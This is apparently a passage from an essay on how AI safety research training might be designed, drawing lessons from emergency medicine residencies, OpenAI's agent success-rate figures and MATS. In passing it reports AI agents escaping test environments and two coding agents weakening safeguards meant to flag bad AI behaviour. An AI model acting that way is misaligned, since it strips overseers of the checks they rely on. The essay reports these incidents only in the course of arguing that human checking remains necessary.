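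*Cracking the code on the emergency medicine match* describes an earlier case in anaesthesia. A 1994 study predicted too many anaesthetists, American applicants avoided the specialty, and by 2001 forecasters expected a significant shortage. Students react to a forecast within a year, but their choices change the number of qualified doctors only when they would have finished training.

A forecast of demand for AI safety researchers in 2031 would rest on guesses about future laws, company budgets and how much of the work AI will do, and it would very likely be off by more than one percentage point. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer training that keeps other careers open.

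### The dispute over a fourth year

American emergency residencies last either three or four years, and in 2025 ACGME's committee proposed four years for all of them. Its members had listed what a trainee should experience without considering the total time, and the list didn't fit into three years. John Wiegenstein had run into the same problem in the 1970s when he added up the other specialties' requests. The committee also cited shorter shifts, in which trainees see fewer patients, and a falling pass rate in the specialty's examinations.

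The committee asked 173 programme directors how many months of rotations a trainee needed. Directors of three-year programmes said about 42 on average, and directors of four-year programmes said about 51. Both averages exceeded the length of the directors' own programmes, so the survey would have supported a longer course whatever the present length.

Adding a fourth year to a three-year programme means either training fewer specialists or paying for more trainees. A three-year programme with 18 trainees takes six new ones a year. If training lasts four years and the total stays at 18, the programme can take an average of only 4.5 a year and will produce a quarter fewer specialists. To keep taking six a year, it has to pay for 24 trainees instead of 18. Sheng and colleagues expect the extra year to put off some students, including those from poorer families, at least for a while.

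The committee also conceded Lutz Fritsche's point, made in Berlin, that trainees in surgery and paediatrics may lead fewer resuscitations if emergency trainees must lead more.

ACGME's board did not approve the fourth year, so three-year programmes can continue for now. ACGME said it needed more data and would develop a pilot. Other new training requirements will take effect in July 2028. The emergency physicians' college (ACEP) and the residents' association had asked for the delay, and ACEP welcomed the decision on 10 June in *ACGME Will Seek More Input on Proposed Changes to EM Residency Programs* (2026).

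Emergency medicine has had residencies since 1970 and still lacks the data to settle how long they should be. A doctor who used to do hiring said, in a reply to emskeptic, that graduates of four-year programmes started out better but that he or she saw no difference after five or ten years. That is one person's impression, but a pilot could test it by following both groups into their careers. AI safety would have to choose a length for its training with far less experience to go on.

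### A curriculum that keeps changing

The first doctors to train entirely under the 2028 rules will finish in 2031 at the earliest, six years after the committee published its proposals. Emergency medicine can tolerate this delay because patients' bodies don't change much, but AI changes faster. Someone who started a five-year course in AI safety in autumn 2021 would have begun a year before ChatGPT came out and graduated in 2026, when companies were dealing with AI agents that escaped from their test environments.

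Tests of AI models also go out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If an examiner asked candidates to run last year's evaluation, it might no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

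Some AI safety skills should stay useful longer than others, such as designing an experiment, calculating how many runs it takes to find a rare fault, and working out what went wrong after an incident. An examination could concentrate on these. Peter Rosen similarly defended emergency medicine by pointing to how its doctors reason. But statisticians and aviation engineers already learn many of these skills, so an employer could hire them and teach them about language models on the job. Supporters of a certificate in AI safety would have to show that its holders do better than such recruits.

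### When agents do the junior work

AI now does part of the research that a specialty would train people for. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 23 per cent of those assigned without human help in March and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

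These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't mean that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. They may have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, which would raise the success rate, or started to trust the agents with harder tasks, which would lower it.

The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A company might give a beginner the job of watching training runs, to learn what a normal one looks like. If agents take over such jobs, experienced researchers will get more done, but newcomers may miss the practice they need to become experienced. A training programme could reserve some of this work for people, as hospitals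 let trainees do procedures that a consultant would finish sooner.

Agents also make practice more expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. At that rate, a MATS fellow's $24,000 computing budget would last ten days. Trainees outside the big companies may therefore learn a slower way of working than their future employers use.

None of this shows that AI developers will need fewer safety staff. EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's own coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, so people still have to check the agents' work. OpenAI's measure of the effort its researchers put into safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September. The company attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved from other work, and the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests that a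 company can expand its safety work within months by moving staff into it, while a five-year specialty could not have produced new specialists before 2031. The measure doesn't show how good the newcomers were at safety work.

### Three designs

AI safety could follow the full specialty model, with direct entry, several years of supervised work and an examination. It could instead add a shorter qualification to existing training in machine learning, as Germany does in emergency medicine. Or companies could require all their engineers to spend time in a safety team, much as two sceptics in Berlin proposed for medical trainees.

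| Design | Main cost | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Full specialty | Years of training before anyone qualifies, and teachers taken from research | People changing careers, and those who can't afford the training |
| Additional qualification | About a year of supervised work for each person, and an examination that needs frequent revision | People from biology, law or aviation safety, unless the rules accept their first field |
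| Compulsory rotations | Engineering time, and safety staff's time to supervise | People outside the companies, and anyone at a company with no safety team |

A full specialty would give its members the strongest common identity, and perhaps more courage to refuse an employer, but it would also tie them most closely to one kind of job. Emskeptic's main complaint was that family doctors who tire of the emergency department can go back to family practice, while emergency specialists mostly can't. In a field where agents' success rates doubled in seven months, being unable to switch is a serious risk to ask a 22-year-old to take. Employers that required the certificate early would exclude most of the people who now do the work, and could run short of staff as French emergency departments did.

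The additional qualification carries less risk for the individual, because a machine-learning engineer who earns it can return to ordinary engineering. Emskeptic proposed something similar for American doctors, with training in primary care followed by an optional year of emergency medicine. For AI, the certificate could expire after two or three years unless the holder passed a short test on new methods. The rules would need to admit people from several first careers. Applicants to the MATS programme before summer 2026 were split fairly evenly between those with a bachelor's, a master's and a doctorate as their highest degree, so even a rule requiring a particular level of degree would exclude many current applicants.

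Rotations are the quickest to start, since a company needs nobody's permission. Suppose it has 400 engineers and each spends three months in the safety team every four years. The team would have 25 visitors at any time:

400 × 3/48 = 25

The company would give up about 6 per cent of its engineering time. If visitors need a month to become useful, they spend a third of that time learning the job, and the permanent staff must teach a new group every three months. Visitors may also hesitate to criticise a model whose developers they will rejoin in a few weeks. Rotations suit a company that wants its engineers to recognise safety problems, but such a company still needs permanent staff to investigate them.

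For now, a developer could combine rotations with permanent safety staff, whom it could hire from any background and test itself. An additional qualification would be worthwhile if someone showed that its exam predicts good work. MATS could try to show this, because it is already evaluating its selection process and has applicants' scores and mentors' later assessments of the fellows. It could also ask mentors to assess fellows without seeing their scores, then check whether the high scorers found more real faults. It would learn less about low scorers, since it turns most of them away.
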